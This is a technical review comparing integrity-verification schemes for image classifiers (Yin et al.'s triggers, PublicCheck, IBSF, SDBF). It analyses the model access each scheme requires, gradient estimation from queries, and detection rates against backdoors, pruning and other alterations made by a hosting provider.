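Yin, Yin and Zhang write, "we only need to query the target classifier". Yin and colleagues likewise write that their method needs only the target model's predicted probabilities. Those probabilities are enough to calculate the loss, but to reduce it, the trigger's maker must also know how they change when the pixels change.

For the generator, let θ be its weights, x the image it produces and p the target model's probabilities. The chain rule splits the gradient used in training into three factors:

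∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂p · ∂p/∂x · ∂x/∂θ.

The first factor follows from the probabilities that the target model returns. The last comes from the generator, which belongs to the maker. The middle factor is the gradient of the target model's output with respect to its input, and the 2023 update requires it too:

∇D = Σ_i (∂D/∂p_i) ∇p_i.

In the example with the input (1, 1), the gradient of D is the product of 0.462, 0.197 and (2, −1). The first two numbers follow from the probability 0.731, which the API reports, but (2, −1) is the list of the classifier's weights. In a deep network, a calculation through all the layers takes the place of this list. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, does this calculation using the weights of every layer.

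A reseller could use queries to estimate the gradient with respect to the input, but not the gradient with respect to the weights, which Sensitive-Samples need. If the reseller changes the first coordinate from 1 to 1.001, the probability rises from 0.73106 to 0.73145. Dividing the increase by 0.001 gives 0.39, the correct rate to two decimal places. Repeating this for every coordinate is called the method of forward differences. Neither paper describes a way to estimate the gradient from queries.

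Estimating one gradient by forward differences takes 12,289 queries for a TinyImageNet picture: one for the image itself and one for each of its 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. Over 10,000 steps, a single trigger would take 122,890,000 queries, which would cost about $123,000 at a tenth of a cent per query.

Yin and colleagues report that 10,000 steps on a TinyImageNet picture took about 160 seconds, or 16 milliseconds a step, on a desktop computer with one Nvidia 2070 graphics card. With forward differences, the computer would have had to classify about 768,000 images a second. The TinyImageNet classifier was VGG19, a 19-layer network that needs roughly 1.6 billion multiplications for an image of that size, so this would have required hundreds of times the card's peak rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. With backpropagation, each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the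 network, which the card could easily complete in 16 milliseconds.

Yin and colleagues therefore very likely used backpropagation, which requires the target model's weights. This is an inference from the timing and the formula, since their paper does not describe how the software obtained the gradient. The timings in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* support it. Running 1,000 steps on 150 images took 13.92 seconds with the 2023 method on ResNet18, and 14.11 seconds with the study's own gradient-based method. If the images had the usual CIFAR-10 size, forward differences would have required about 461 million classifications in those 14 seconds.

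The evidence for the 2022 generator is less direct because the paper gives no running time. The generator was trained for 300 rounds with 100 triggers. Even with only one update per round, forward differences on CIFAR-10 images would have taken about 92 million queries. The paper would probably have mentioned so many queries, especially since it presents query-only access as its main contribution.

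The claim may come from a looser meaning of "black-box". Common machine-learning software computes the gradient with a single command, so the user never has to look at the weights or the layers. In that sense the method needs no details of the network and works for any architecture. But the software needs the complete network in memory, which an API does not provide.

Yin, Yin and Zhang describe a scenario in which the developer makes the triggers before uploading the network, so the developer can use the weights. Yin and colleagues still prefer to avoid using them, because making new triggers after every update requires repeated access that could expose the weights to attackers. That risk remains if the triggers are made with backpropagation.

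### How the papers classify the access

Researchers from the same group have classified these schemes in different ways. The next table compares what three of their publications record about access during setup.

| Scheme | 2022 paper | 2023 paper | Survey by Gao and colleagues | What the setup involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2021 | Black-box | White-box | White-box | Changing the target model's weights |
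| Yin, Yin and Zhang, 2022 | Black-box | "Decision-based" black-box | Black-box | The gradient of the target model's output with respect to its input |
| Yin and colleagues, 2023 | Not yet published | "Decision-based" black-box | White-box, for the follow-up *FTG* | The gradient of the target model's output with respect to its input |

The 2022 and 2023 papers probably conflict over the 2021 scheme because they cover different parts of its setup. The column in the 2022 paper covers only how triggers are generated, and anyone with the key can generate the pseudo-random images without access to the network. The 2023 paper classifies the whole watermarking process, including retraining. Its classification is more useful to a reseller, because the images cannot serve as triggers until somebody has trained the network on them.

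The term "decision-based" causes a separate problem. It comes from research on adversarial examples, where it describes attacks that use only the model's final answer. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the top-1 label as an example of such an answer, and distinguishes these attacks from score-based ones, which use scores or probabilities. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) draws the same distinction. Yin and colleagues cite *AutoDA* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) for the term. An earlier version of that work, *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021), also limits the attacker to final labels. Hang Su worked on both *AutoDA* and the 2023 trigger paper.

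By this definition, the 2023 method is decision-based only during verification, which works with labels alone. Its setup loss requires the whole probability vector, so setup would be score-based if the maker estimated the gradient from queries, and is white-box if the maker uses backpropagation.

The follow-up, *FTG: Score-based black-box watermarking by fragile trigger generation for deep model integrity verification*, appeared in a journal in 2024, and "score-based" is the more accurate term. In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe *FTG* as using adversarial-attack techniques to find inputs for which every class is equally likely, the same aim as in the 2023 paper. Yet they list it among the schemes that need the weights to generate triggers. The survey does not explain this classification, but Gao and Zhaoxia Yin worked on both *FTG* and the survey, which makes it somewhat more credible.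 The survey still lists the 2022 generator as one of three schemes that need only queries at both stages, even though its training depends on the same kind of gradient.

### What a reseller could do with queries

A reseller could use fewer queries by estimating the gradient less precisely. *AutoZOOM* (2018), a method for attacking networks through queries, changes all the pixel values at once in a random direction, measures the effect on the output, and averages the results over several directions. It does this instead of changing the values one at a time because a large photograph has about 270,000 of them. With ten directions, each step takes 11 queries, so 10,000 steps would take 110,000 queries instead of 123 million.

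However, the estimates would be much rougher, and the reseller might need more steps. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) analyses a version that uses s random directions at right angles to one another in n dimensions. The number of steps is proportional to n/s and the number of queries per step to s + 1, so the total number of queries hardly depends on s. For a TinyImageNet picture, ten directions would require about 1,229 times as many steps as the full gradient, but only about 10% more queries in total. This is a theoretical result for reaching a given accuracy under ideal settings. A reseller who needs only a reasonably close tie could stop much sooner, but neither trigger paper measures how sensitive the resulting images would be.

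Rounding by the API creates another difficulty. In the earlier example, a change of 0.001 in the input moved the probability from 0.73106 to 0.73145. An API that reports two decimals would return 0.73 both times, and the estimated gradient would be zero. A larger change makes the difference visible, but over a longer distance the slope itself changes. For a change of size h, the 2026 analysis bounds the error in each direction by

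Lh/2 + 2e/h,

where e is the largest error in a reported value and L limits how quickly the slope can vary. The best choice of h gives a bound of 2√(eL). With L = 1 and probabilities reported to four decimals, e is 0.00005 and the bound is about 0.014. If moving one pixel across its whole range changes the probability by less than one percentage point, rounding could reverse the sign of the estimated slope. The 2023 update uses only that sign.

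A simpler search needs only labels. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes HopSkipJumpAttack, which samples points near the boundary to estimate its direction and uses binary search to approach the original image. A reseller could use the binary search alone, starting with two photographs that get different labels. The reseller queries the image halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. After 20 queries, the interval is about a millionth of its original length.

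This finds a tie between two classes, so each trigger has at best about an even chance of exposing a small random alteration. At that rate, 99% detection would need seven independent triggers, which would take about 140 queries to make. But a blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, so a provider could easily recognise it as a test.

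## PublicCheck: triggers made from queries alone

PublicCheck also makes its triggers from queries alone, but its designers want them to pass as ordinary images, and blended photographs would not. *Integrity Fingerprinting of DNN with Double Black-box Design and Verification* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the scheme, and Wang and colleagues published the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023.

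They have in mind a reseller who licenses a network as an encrypted or compiled program, and so can run it but can't read the weights. *Michscan* (2025), which describes a way to check a network from the power its chip consumes, notes that to protect their intellectual property, owners may give licensees only black-box access. The reseller's customers are in an even weaker position, because they have only the provider's API, and the provider may have altered the network.

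Wang and colleagues call a check private if only honest parties may have the test material, and public if anyone may have it, including the provider. A public check needs a practically unlimited supply of triggers, because many customers will test the same network many times and the provider can collect the triggers they send. The triggers must also look natural.

### Moving an image across the boundary

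PublicCheck changes an image through an autoencoder, a pair of networks that the maker of the triggers trains on sample images. The encoder compresses an image x into a shorter description, its latent code z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The maker then proceeds as follows:

1. The maker encodes an ordinary image, called the reference image.
2. The maker changes the code, decodes it and queries the target model, looking for the smallest change μ that gives the decoded image a different label.
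3. The maker draws many random changes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and decodes each one. Some of these images keep the original label and others have crossed the boundary.
4. The maker discards the images that look unnatural, picks one of the rest at random and records the target model's label for it.
5. The maker repeats this with other reference images until there are enough triggers.

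Changing the code alters the picture more naturally than changing individual pixels. In the autoencoder for handwritten digits, each number in the code controls one attribute, such as how crooked a stroke is. The autoencoder for faces separates shape and style from texture and colour, and the maker changes only the texture.

*Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) had already searched an autoencoder's codes for the input on which the original and a modified network differ most. PublicCheck needs only the original network because it looks for a change of label.

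For step 4, the maker measures how different two images look with LPIPS, a score that compares the features another network extracts from them. The maker takes about ten ordinary images of the class and computes the average distance between them. A candidate passes if its distance to each of these images is below that average. About a quarter of the candidates passed, compared with 1% of Sensitive-Samples under a similar threshold. But many ordinary images would probably fail too, since some distances between them must be above average. The accepted triggers may therefore be more alike than the images in real traffic are.

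### Why the search needs no gradient of the target model

If y is the original label and p_c the probability of class c, the search tries to reduce

L = max(0, log p_y − max_{c≠y} log p_c).

This is zero once another class ties with y or overtakes it. Wang and colleagues replace the gradient that the 2022 and 2023 triggers required with an estimate from a method called evolution strategies. They draw n random changes Δz around the current value μ, query the target model on each decoded image, and compute

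slope ≈ (1/n) Σ L(Δz) (Δz − μ)/σ².

Take the classifier with weights (2, −1), and suppose a decoder turns the single code t into the input (1 − t, 1 + t). At t = 0 the input is (1, 1), with a score of 1. The maker queries t = 0.1 and t = −0.1, and the API returns probabilities of 0.668 and 0.786 for class A. The losses are log(0.668/0.332) = 0.7 and log(0.786/0.214) = 1.3. With σ = 0.1, the estimate is

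(0.7 × 10 − 1.3 × 10)/2 = −3.

The true slope is also −3, since the score is 2(1 − t) − (1 + t) = 1 − 3t. The maker found this slope without knowing the weights. Moving t by 0.1 times the slope, in the direction that lowers the loss, gives t = 0.3, close to the tie at t = 1/3.

Training the autoencoder does require gradients, but only the autoencoder's own, and the maker has its weights.

Wang and colleagues say the search has to find only one number, the size of the change to the chosen code, and generally takes fewer than 100 rounds. At two queries per round, as in the example, this would be fewer than 200 queries per reference image. Forward differences need far more, 12,289 queries for one step on a TinyImageNet picture.

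The loss needs the probabilities, so this version of the search would not work with an API that returns only labels. A maker who sees only labels could instead increase the change in small steps until the label flips. Wang and colleagues mention a greedy search of this kind. Verification needs only top-1 labels in either case.

Wang and colleagues call PublicCheck the first practical method for public verification that needs only queries at both stages. In 2019, Le Merrer and Trédan tested images of random pixels, which can also be made without the weights, but a provider could easily tell them from photographs.

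### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested three small to medium-sized image classifiers. They planted three kinds of backdoor in each, all of which worked more than 95% of the time. They also pruned the networks. On three of the image collections, they removed between 15% and about 24% of the weights and retrained the remaining ones, which changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. The table gives the detection rates with two triggers, using labels alone.

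| Images | Network | Backdoors | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet | Over 93% | About 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | About 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 98% | 98.6% |
| FFHQ (faces, classified by gender) | VGG16 | Almost 100% | 98% |

With five triggers, the test detected every alteration every time. It also distinguished a network from others with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. This matters for detecting substitution, because such networks would have similar accuracy.

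A single trigger exposed the backdoors 76% of the time on CIFAR-10 and more than 88% of the time on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues explain that a network with more classes has a more complicated boundary, so the maker has more places to test. The 2023 triggers did worse as the number of classes grew, so the advantage may come from looking for a change of label rather than a tie among all the classes.

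For comparison, randomly chosen ordinary images detected the backdoors 10–20% of the time and detected pruning 10–15% of the time. The paper doesn't make clear whether these are rates for single images. If they are, a customer would need between 21 and 44 ordinary images to reach 99% detection, and would need a few dozen fewer queries per check with PublicCheck.

Wang and colleagues also report that two Sensitive-Samples detected compression of the CIFAR-10 network about 84.4% of the time, compared with 98% for two of their own triggers. The 84.4% figure may not be a new measurement, because He and colleagues had already published a rate of 84.44% for a different network with its weights reduced to 8 bits.

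These rates have the same limitation as those for Sensitive-Samples, because they come from drawing new triggers many times (here 1,000) for a few altered networks. All the alterations involved retraining, which tends to move the boundary in many places. Wang and colleagues did not test flipped bits, reduced precision or light fine-tuning, which can change a network much less.

### Closeness to the boundary and the cost of a trigger

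The standard deviation σ determines how far the triggers lie from the boundary. In the example with the code t, a σ of 0.05 around the tie gives typical scores of about ±0.15. A σ of 0.5 gives about ±1.5, so a small alteration would flip far fewer labels than with the smaller σ. A larger σ also makes the search faster, because it can take bigger steps. The next table shows both effects, with times for faces on a laptop with a graphics card.

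| σ | Detection with one trigger | Two triggers | Five triggers | Triggers needed for 100% | Time per face trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 100% | 5 | 44.4 s |
| 0.05 (default) | 59.0% | 94.9% | 100% | 5 | 9.1 s |
| 0.10 | 44.5% | 87.9% | 95.5% | 7 | 4.8 s |
| 0.50 | 30.3% | 53.4% | 84.3% | 9 | 1.2 s |

The jump from one trigger to two is larger than expected. At the default setting, two independent triggers would catch only 1 − 0.41² = 83.2% of altered networks, not 94.9%. If the maker picks triggers at random, as the paper describes, 83.2% should be close to the upper limit, because two random triggers flip independently on any given altered network, and averaging over networks that are easier or harder to catch can only lower the combined rate.

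Wang and colleagues suggest that each additional trigger tests a different part of the boundary, but picking triggers at random doesn't ensure this. Using reference images from different classes doesn't explain the jump either, because two triggers still reached 92.1% when all the images came from one class. The results for five triggers are easier to accept, since five independent triggers would already reach 98.8%.

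Wang and colleagues report that a PublicCheck trigger takes about one second to make, compared with 369 seconds for a Sensitive-Sample for a face network. They got the second figure by dividing the 3,690 seconds needed for ten Sensitive-Samples, but that total includes making 100 candidates and keeping the best ten. Making a single Sensitive-Sample without this selection took about 30 seconds, and He and colleagues had reported 3.2 seconds on their own equipment.

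The one-second figure applies at σ = 0.5, where a customer needs nine triggers instead of five. At the default setting, a face trigger takes 9.1 seconds, about a third as long as an unselected Sensitive-Sample. The maker must also train the autoencoder first, which takes hours for larger images, although one autoencoder can serve several networks that handle similar images.

### Why each trigger is for one use

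A provider that has seen a trigger can store the right answer, and it can pose as a customer to collect more triggers. In Wang and colleagues' design, a server therefore issues new triggers for each check. It can make them by drawing another random change, varying the reference image, or changing several parts of the code at once. Wang and colleagues also suggest limiting each customer to, for example, ten checks a day.

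A provider could still learn from used triggers how to answer new ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained altered networks to give the expected labels on leaked triggers. After training on 1,000 leaked triggers per class, the altered network gave the expected label on more than 80% of new Sensitive-Samples, but on fewer than 2% of new PublicCheck triggers. They argue that changes to the latent code scatter triggers across unpredictable parts of the boundary, while changes to pixels leave a pattern that a network can learn. In earlier work, He and colleagues found that such training made alterations easier to detect with Sensitive-Samples, so whether it helps the provider may depend on how many triggers the provider has.

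A provider that can recognise triggers, even fresh ones, can answer them from a clean copy of the target model. Wang and colleagues tried to identify triggers by passing images through an autoencoder and measuring how much they changed. This exposed more than 91.2% of test images with altered pixels but fewer than 2.3% of PublicCheck triggers. Catching 90% of PublicCheck triggers would have meant also flagging about half of ordinary images. A classifier trained on leaked triggers did no better than guessing. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the triggers pass as ordinary traffic. It also reports lower detection rates per query, especially for models fine-tuned only in the last layer.

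### Who still holds the network

The person running a PublicCheck test needs no weights, but the system still needs a reference copy of the target model to produce the recorded labels. In Wang and colleagues' arrangement, a secure server independent of the provider makes and stores the triggers.

| Party | What it has | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights and training data | Supplies the licensed model and sample images |
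| Verification server | A copy it can run, the autoencoder and unused triggers | Makes triggers and records the labels |
| Reseller or user | An account with the provider | Sends about five triggers and compares the answers |
| Provider | The weights of the served model | Answers the queries |

The server's copy can be a sealed program, so the developer doesn't have to reveal the weights to whoever runs the server, which is an advantage over Sensitive-Samples. But if the developer makes the triggers, the weights are available anyway, so later researchers object that generating triggers from queries alone has little benefit.

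The autoencoder also needs images similar to the training data. Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of each training set for it and did not train the classifier on those images. When they used only a twentieth, detection fell by at most two percentage points, but the average reconstruction error was 63% higher until they improved the autoencoder with further training. Public photographs may be enough for faces, but the developer would probably have to supply the data for medical scans or a company's private documents.

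A trigger maker with enough data can also train a substitute for the target model, alter a copy of it, and look for images on which the two versions disagree. The genuine model still has to label the chosen images. This method raised detection with one trigger by 22 percentage points on MNIST and about 11 on CIFAR-10.

Customers must also trust the server, which could rig the test by recording labels from a compressed network. Wang and colleagues propose managing the triggers with a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. Customers could then check that nobody has changed a stored label, but not that the label came from an unaltered network.

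A reseller without a licensed copy could run the same search against the provider's API and record its answers. The triggers would then reveal changes made after that day. If the provider was already serving an altered network, that version would become the reference, and the test would raise an alarm when the provider restored the genuine one.

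## Intersecting-boundary fingerprints and the case for using the weights at setup

PublicCheck places each trigger near a tie between two classes. IBSF, the scheme described in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024), makes more classes tie. Like PublicCheck, IBSF compares only top-1 labels at verification, but it uses the target model's weights to make the triggers. Bai and colleagues argue that making triggers from queries alone has almost no practical benefit.

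### Making K classes tie

IBSF starts from an ordinary image. If y_i is the probability that the target model gives to class i, the owner makes a trigger as follows:

1. The owner picks K classes, by default the K that the target model ranks highest for the image.
2. The owner computes the partial entropy H = −Σ y_i log y_i, where the sum covers only the K chosen classes.
3. Using backpropagation, the owner finds how H changes with each pixel and moves the pixels in the direction that raises it.
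4. If the image has moved further from the original than a set distance, the owner pulls it back to that distance.
5. The owner repeats steps 2 to 4 and then records the target model's label for the finished image.

Step 3 needs the weights, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The table shows how the choice of K changes the search target for a three-class classifier.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | H with K = 2 (A and B) | H with K = 3 |
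|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.297 | 0.375 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 | 0.736 | 1.086 |
| One third each | 0.732 | 1.099 |

With K = 3, the even split has the highest value. With K = 2, the highest value is at about 37% each rather than 50%, because −y log y peaks at y = 1/e. Bai and colleagues write that the classes outside the chosen group should end up near zero, but their formula produces this only when K is at least 3. The difference matters little in practice, since A and B are still tied for the highest probability and the trigger still lies on the boundary between them.

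If K equals the number of classes, the search looks for a tie among all of them, as in AID and the 2023 triggers of Yin and colleagues. A smaller K gives more variety. Ten classes contain 210 groups of six but only one group of ten, so triggers with K = 6 can test many more parts of the boundary. Bai and colleagues expect this variety to make it harder for an attacker who has seen some triggers to prepare for the rest.

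### The log K argument

Bai and colleagues offer a proof that triggers become more sensitive as K grows. They measure the sensitivity of an input by the cross-entropy between the target model's probabilities p_i and the altered model's probabilities q_i, averaged over possible alterations:

S = E[−Σ q_i log p_i].

They assume that an alteration is equally likely to push the boundary in any direction, so the changes in each probability average out to zero. The average of q_i is then p_i, and S becomes −Σ p_i log p_i, the entropy of the original probabilities. At an exact tie among K classes, the entropy equals log K, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten.

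If the network is unaltered, q_i equals p_i and the cross-entropy is log K rather than zero. It is still log K after an alteration. For example, if two classes tie at 50% and an alteration moves them to 90% and 10%, the cross-entropy is −0.9 log 0.5 − 0.1 log 0.5 = log 2, the same as before. The cross-entropy therefore depends only on the trigger's starting position and doesn't measure how strongly the trigger reacts.

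Subtracting the starting value does not fix the proof. *Boundary Intersection Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, an abstract by Bai, He and colleagues on the same idea, defines sensitivity through changes in cross-entropy. But if the changes in each probability average to zero, so does the change in cross-entropy, for every input and every K.

Larger ties should work better for a simpler reason. If an alteration shifts K tied scores at random, the recorded label should change with probability 1 − 1/K, as with the 2023 triggers. This probability rises from 50% at K = 2 to 90% at K = 10, a factor of 1.8, whereas a rate proportional to log K would rise by a factor of 3.3.

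In the hardest test that Bai and colleagues describe in detail, the rate rose from 35.7% at K = 2 to 65.2% at K = 10, a factor of 1.83. Both rates are a little over 70% of what the simple calculation predicts, possibly because the alteration was sometimes too weak to overcome the trigger's remaining distance from the tie. Two measurements are too few to establish that detection is proportional to log K, and Bai and colleagues claim only that sensitivity increases with K. The evidence for that claim has to come from the experiments, because the proof does not establish it.

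If the simple calculation is roughly right, adding classes soon brings little further benefit. Going from 2 to 10 classes adds 40 percentage points, while going from 10 to 500, the largest K that Bai and colleagues tried on ImageNet, could add fewer than 10.

### Detection with one trigger and with five

The experiments used a 20-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network for traffic signs and DenseNet121 for ImageNet. Bai and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in each network, pruned 20% of it and retrained the rest, and flipped the single bit that did the most damage. They also made two much gentler changes. For the "degradation" attack, they gave one training image a wrong label and fine-tuned all the layers on it. For the "targeted" attack, they gave one training image the wrong label that was easiest to reach and fine-tuned only the last layer.

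The experiments produced ten altered networks for each alteration and tested each network 100 times with triggers drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. The rates for Sensitive-Samples and PublicCheck came from many triggers but very few altered networks, so the results here are a better measure of how detection varies from one altered network to the next, though ten is still a small number.

The 35.7% and 65.2% rates are for the targeted attack on CIFAR-10. For the same attack at K = 10, Bai and colleagues give IBSF's improvement over PublicCheck as "1.32×". If this means an increase of 132%, PublicCheck's rate is about 28%. The table extends these rates to larger trigger sets, assuming that the triggers change independently.

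| Triggers | Detection with one | Calculated detection with five | Calculated number needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PublicCheck | About 28% (implied) | 81% | 14 |
| IBSF, K = 2 | 35.7% | 89.0% | 11 |
| IBSF, K = 10 | 65.2% | 99.5% | 5 |

Bai and colleagues report that five IBSF triggers detected every alteration in every test on CIFAR-10 once K was greater than 8. This is slightly better than expected if the triggers were independent. The expected detection rate for the targeted attack was 99.5%, or about five misses in 1,000 tests, and differences between the ten altered networks could only have raised the number of misses. The discrepancy of half a percentage point might be due to rounding. It is much smaller than the one in PublicCheck's results, where two triggers did about 12 points better than the formula predicts.

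The only compression Bai and colleagues tested was pruning, which removed some weights and retrained the rest. They did not test storing the weights in fewer bits, an alteration that changes all of them slightly and matters to a host's paying customers. They also do not report how often numerical noise on different hardware makes an unaltered network fail the test. A ten-way tie could make such failures more likely.

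Better triggers cannot catch every alteration, because some would go undetected with any feasible number of queries, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

### Comparison with Sensitive-Samples and PublicCheck

IBSF did better than both older schemes in most of the tests. For the targeted attack at K = 10, its detection rate with one trigger was 89% higher than PublicCheck's on traffic signs and 47% higher on ImageNet. At K = 2, IBSF and PublicCheck performed about equally well, as expected, since both then search for ties between two classes.

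IBSF did worse than Sensitive-Samples in one comparison. With a single trigger and K = 2, it detected one of the backdoors 3.7% less often on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% less often on traffic signs. Bai and colleagues explain that this backdoor heavily changes the last layer, and Sensitive-Samples react to changes in that layer's weights. But Sensitive-Samples did poorly on the targeted attack, which changes only the last layer, so the size of the change must matter as well as its location. At K = 10, IBSF detected the backdoor more often than Sensitive-Samples too, by up to 16.7% on CIFAR-10 and 18.5% on traffic signs.

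The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Sensitive-Samples when a test uses five triggers. That method, by He and colleagues, selects samples as a group so that each activates neurons the others leave silent. Bai and colleagues selected groups of ten this way, but then pooled 100 such groups and drew five samples at random from the pool. Those five would usually come from different groups, so they may not complement one another. This does not affect the results for single triggers.

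Bai and colleagues also did not test AID or the 2023 triggers, although they describe both as similar to IBSF with K equal to the number of classes. They say their entropy formula is more efficient than the squared differences those schemes use. Without a direct comparison, it is hard to know how much of IBSF's advantage comes from its formula and how much from using ties among many classes, which the other two schemes already did.

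Hoque and colleagues, who did not work on any of these schemes, compared the schemes' sensitivity on 270 altered networks. IBSF triggers changed label 39 percentage points more often than ordinary images, compared with 22 points for PublicCheck and 6 for Sensitive-Samples. These results support the ranking, but they also found that a provider can learn to recognise triggers of all these kinds, which can cancel the triggers' advantage over ordinary images.

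IBSF triggers also take fewer computing resources to make. Bai and colleagues measured the time and graphics memory needed to make one on an Nvidia RTX 3090.

| Network | Image size | IBSF | Sensitive-Samples | PublicCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 32 × 32 | 0.21 s, 0.17 GB | 1.48 s, 1.25 GB | 0.71 s, 0.91 GB |
| ResNet50 | 224 × 224 | 3.91 s, 0.82 GB | 141.36 s, 7.06 GB | 17.12 s, 4.21 GB |
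| ViT-L-32 (307 million weights) | 224 × 224 | 8.41 s, 3.41 GB | 193.21 s, 14.2 GB | 18.12 s, 5.63 GB |

At these speeds, generating 1,000 triggers for the larger ResNet50 would take 65 minutes with IBSF, nearly five hours with PublicCheck and 39 hours with Sensitive-Samples. Sensitive-Samples is slow because its objective contains gradients with respect to the weights, so improving an image requires the gradient of a gradient. IBSF's objective uses only the output probabilities, so each step needs just one ordinary gradient. Bai and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder for PublicCheck on ImageNet, so an owner who has to train one would need more time.

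IBSF and Sensitive-Samples change individual pixels by amounts that are hard to see. PublicCheck instead redraws the picture through its autoencoder, and Bai and colleagues point to an example in which this distorted a wolf's eye. Bai and colleagues' evidence consists of sample pictures, but Wang and colleagues had found that software detected pixel changes much more easily than the redrawn images.

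Bai and colleagues also tested what happens when triggers leak. They gave 1,000 IBSF triggers to an attacker, who altered the network while keeping the recorded labels on all of them, so these triggers could not detect the change. New triggers made from other source images detected it only about 10% less often than before. The test covered K = 2 and K = 6 but not K = 10, where all the triggers are built to approach the same ten-way tie and one leaked trigger might reveal more about the others.

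### The dispute over query-only generation

Bai and colleagues argue that schemes like PublicCheck don't need to generate triggers through queries alone, because the owner has the weights or can delegate the work to someone with access to the model. The owner can then send the finished triggers to a trusted third party, which passes them on to anyone who wants to run a check. They also argue that query-only generation is risky, because the person who makes the triggers cannot verify the network behind the interface. The recorded answers may therefore come from a network that somebody has already altered.

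The objection about need is fairly strong in the arrangement that Wang and colleagues propose, because the developer already supplies a sealed copy of the network and sample images, and could supply IBSF triggers instead. The sealed copy's remaining advantage is that the server can keep making triggers without going back to the developer. A pool of 1,000 triggers lasts for only 200 checks with five triggers each, so a popular service would need frequent deliveries.

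The objection about risk does not apply to that arrangement, because the developer can sign the sealed program and the server can check the signature before running it. The server can therefore verify where the weights came from without reading them. Access to the weights does not guarantee good recorded answers, because their quality depends on where the reference copy came from. An owner who downloads a backdoored network and computes IBSF triggers from it will record the backdoored network's answers.

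Both objections also assume an owner who is willing to help and does not run the servers. Many people who want to check a network have no such owner. When a developer hosts its own private model, only the developer, which is the party under suspicion, could make triggers from the weights. A reseller's customer usually has no contract with the developer, and an independent auditor may have the same API as everyone else. These people have to make triggers from queries or do without them. A published model doesn't have this problem, because anyone can download the weights and, with the necessary hardware, make IBSF triggers.

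Working without the weights adds less to the cost of a check than the detection rates suggest. For the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, PublicCheck needs a calculated nine more queries per check than the best version of IBSF, which adds less than a cent at a tenth of a cent per query. Making the triggers costs more, because a verifier who wanted IBSF's many-way ties from queries alone would have to estimate gradients. A single estimate by forward differences takes 150,529 queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. A reseller will therefore usually have to settle for two-way ties and send a few more triggers.

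### What a baseline taken from an endpoint can show

A verifier without a reference copy can still record a baseline from the provider's own endpoint. The table compares that baseline with one recorded from a genuine copy, assuming that the trigger set detects every difference.

| Model served when the verifier records the baseline | Model served when the verifier tests it | Baseline from a genuine copy | Baseline from the endpoint |
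|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Genuine | Pass | Pass |
| Genuine | Altered | Alarm | Alarm |
| Altered | The same altered model | Alarm | Pass |
| Altered | Genuine | Pass | Alarm |
| Altered | A different altered model | Alarm | Alarm |

With an endpoint baseline, an alarm shows that the served model has changed, but not which of the two versions is genuine. This is still useful to a company that tested a hosted model before adopting it and wants to know whether its test results still apply, since it doesn't matter for that purpose whether the tested version was the developer's original. A customer who suspects that the provider has served a compressed model from the start learns nothing from a pass.

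A verifier can learn more about an endpoint by comparing it with others. If the developer runs an official service, a reseller's customer can record the baseline there and test the reseller against it. If several hosts offer the same model, a disagreement between them shows that at least one differs from the rest. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the hosts may all buy from the same supplier.

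Repeating a query can also help detect an alteration, even without a baseline. If a deterministic classifier returns two different labels for one image, more than one version is probably answering, or numerical noise has changed which of two nearly tied labels scores higher. If a random tenth of the queries go to an altered model that labels the trigger differently, 20 repetitions of the trigger have an 88% chance of returning both labels.

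The verifier could also get the images and their labels from different sources. A reseller can generate a few images using an unverified endpoint and ask the developer to label them with the original network. The developer does not need to learn a special method or reveal any weights. If the endpoint was already serving an altered network, the images lie near that network's boundary, and the developer's labels should differ from the endpoint's on many of them. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works, but it would remove much of the risk that Bai and colleagues describe.

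### Later schemes from 2025 and 2026

*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses inputs that are both close to a tie and highly sensitive to changes in the weights. Being close to a tie doesn't guarantee this sensitivity. Suppose a classifier with two weights gives class A the score 2x₁ and class B the score x₂. The inputs (1, 1.95) and (10, 19.95) both put A ahead by 0.05, so they have the same probabilities and the same entropy, and IBSF would rate them as equally good. If somebody lowers the first weight from 2 to 1.98, A still leads by 0.03 on the first input but falls behind by 0.15 on the second, so only the second input reveals the change.

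SDBF therefore looks for inputs on which the leading classes have large, nearly equal scores. It also spreads the triggers over different parts of the boundary. In the independent comparison by Hoque and colleagues, SDBF triggers changed label 42 percentage points more often than ordinary images, a margin three points larger than IBSF's. In the version of the SDBF abstract on the conference website, Bai, Li and colleagues write that earlier boundary-based methods lack a theoretical explanation. Three of them had also worked on IBSF, so this is an indirect admission that the log K argument was not a sufficient explanation. The abstract in the published proceedings omits the remark.

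*IrisFP* (2026) cites both IBSF and SDBF but deals with ownership instead of integrity.

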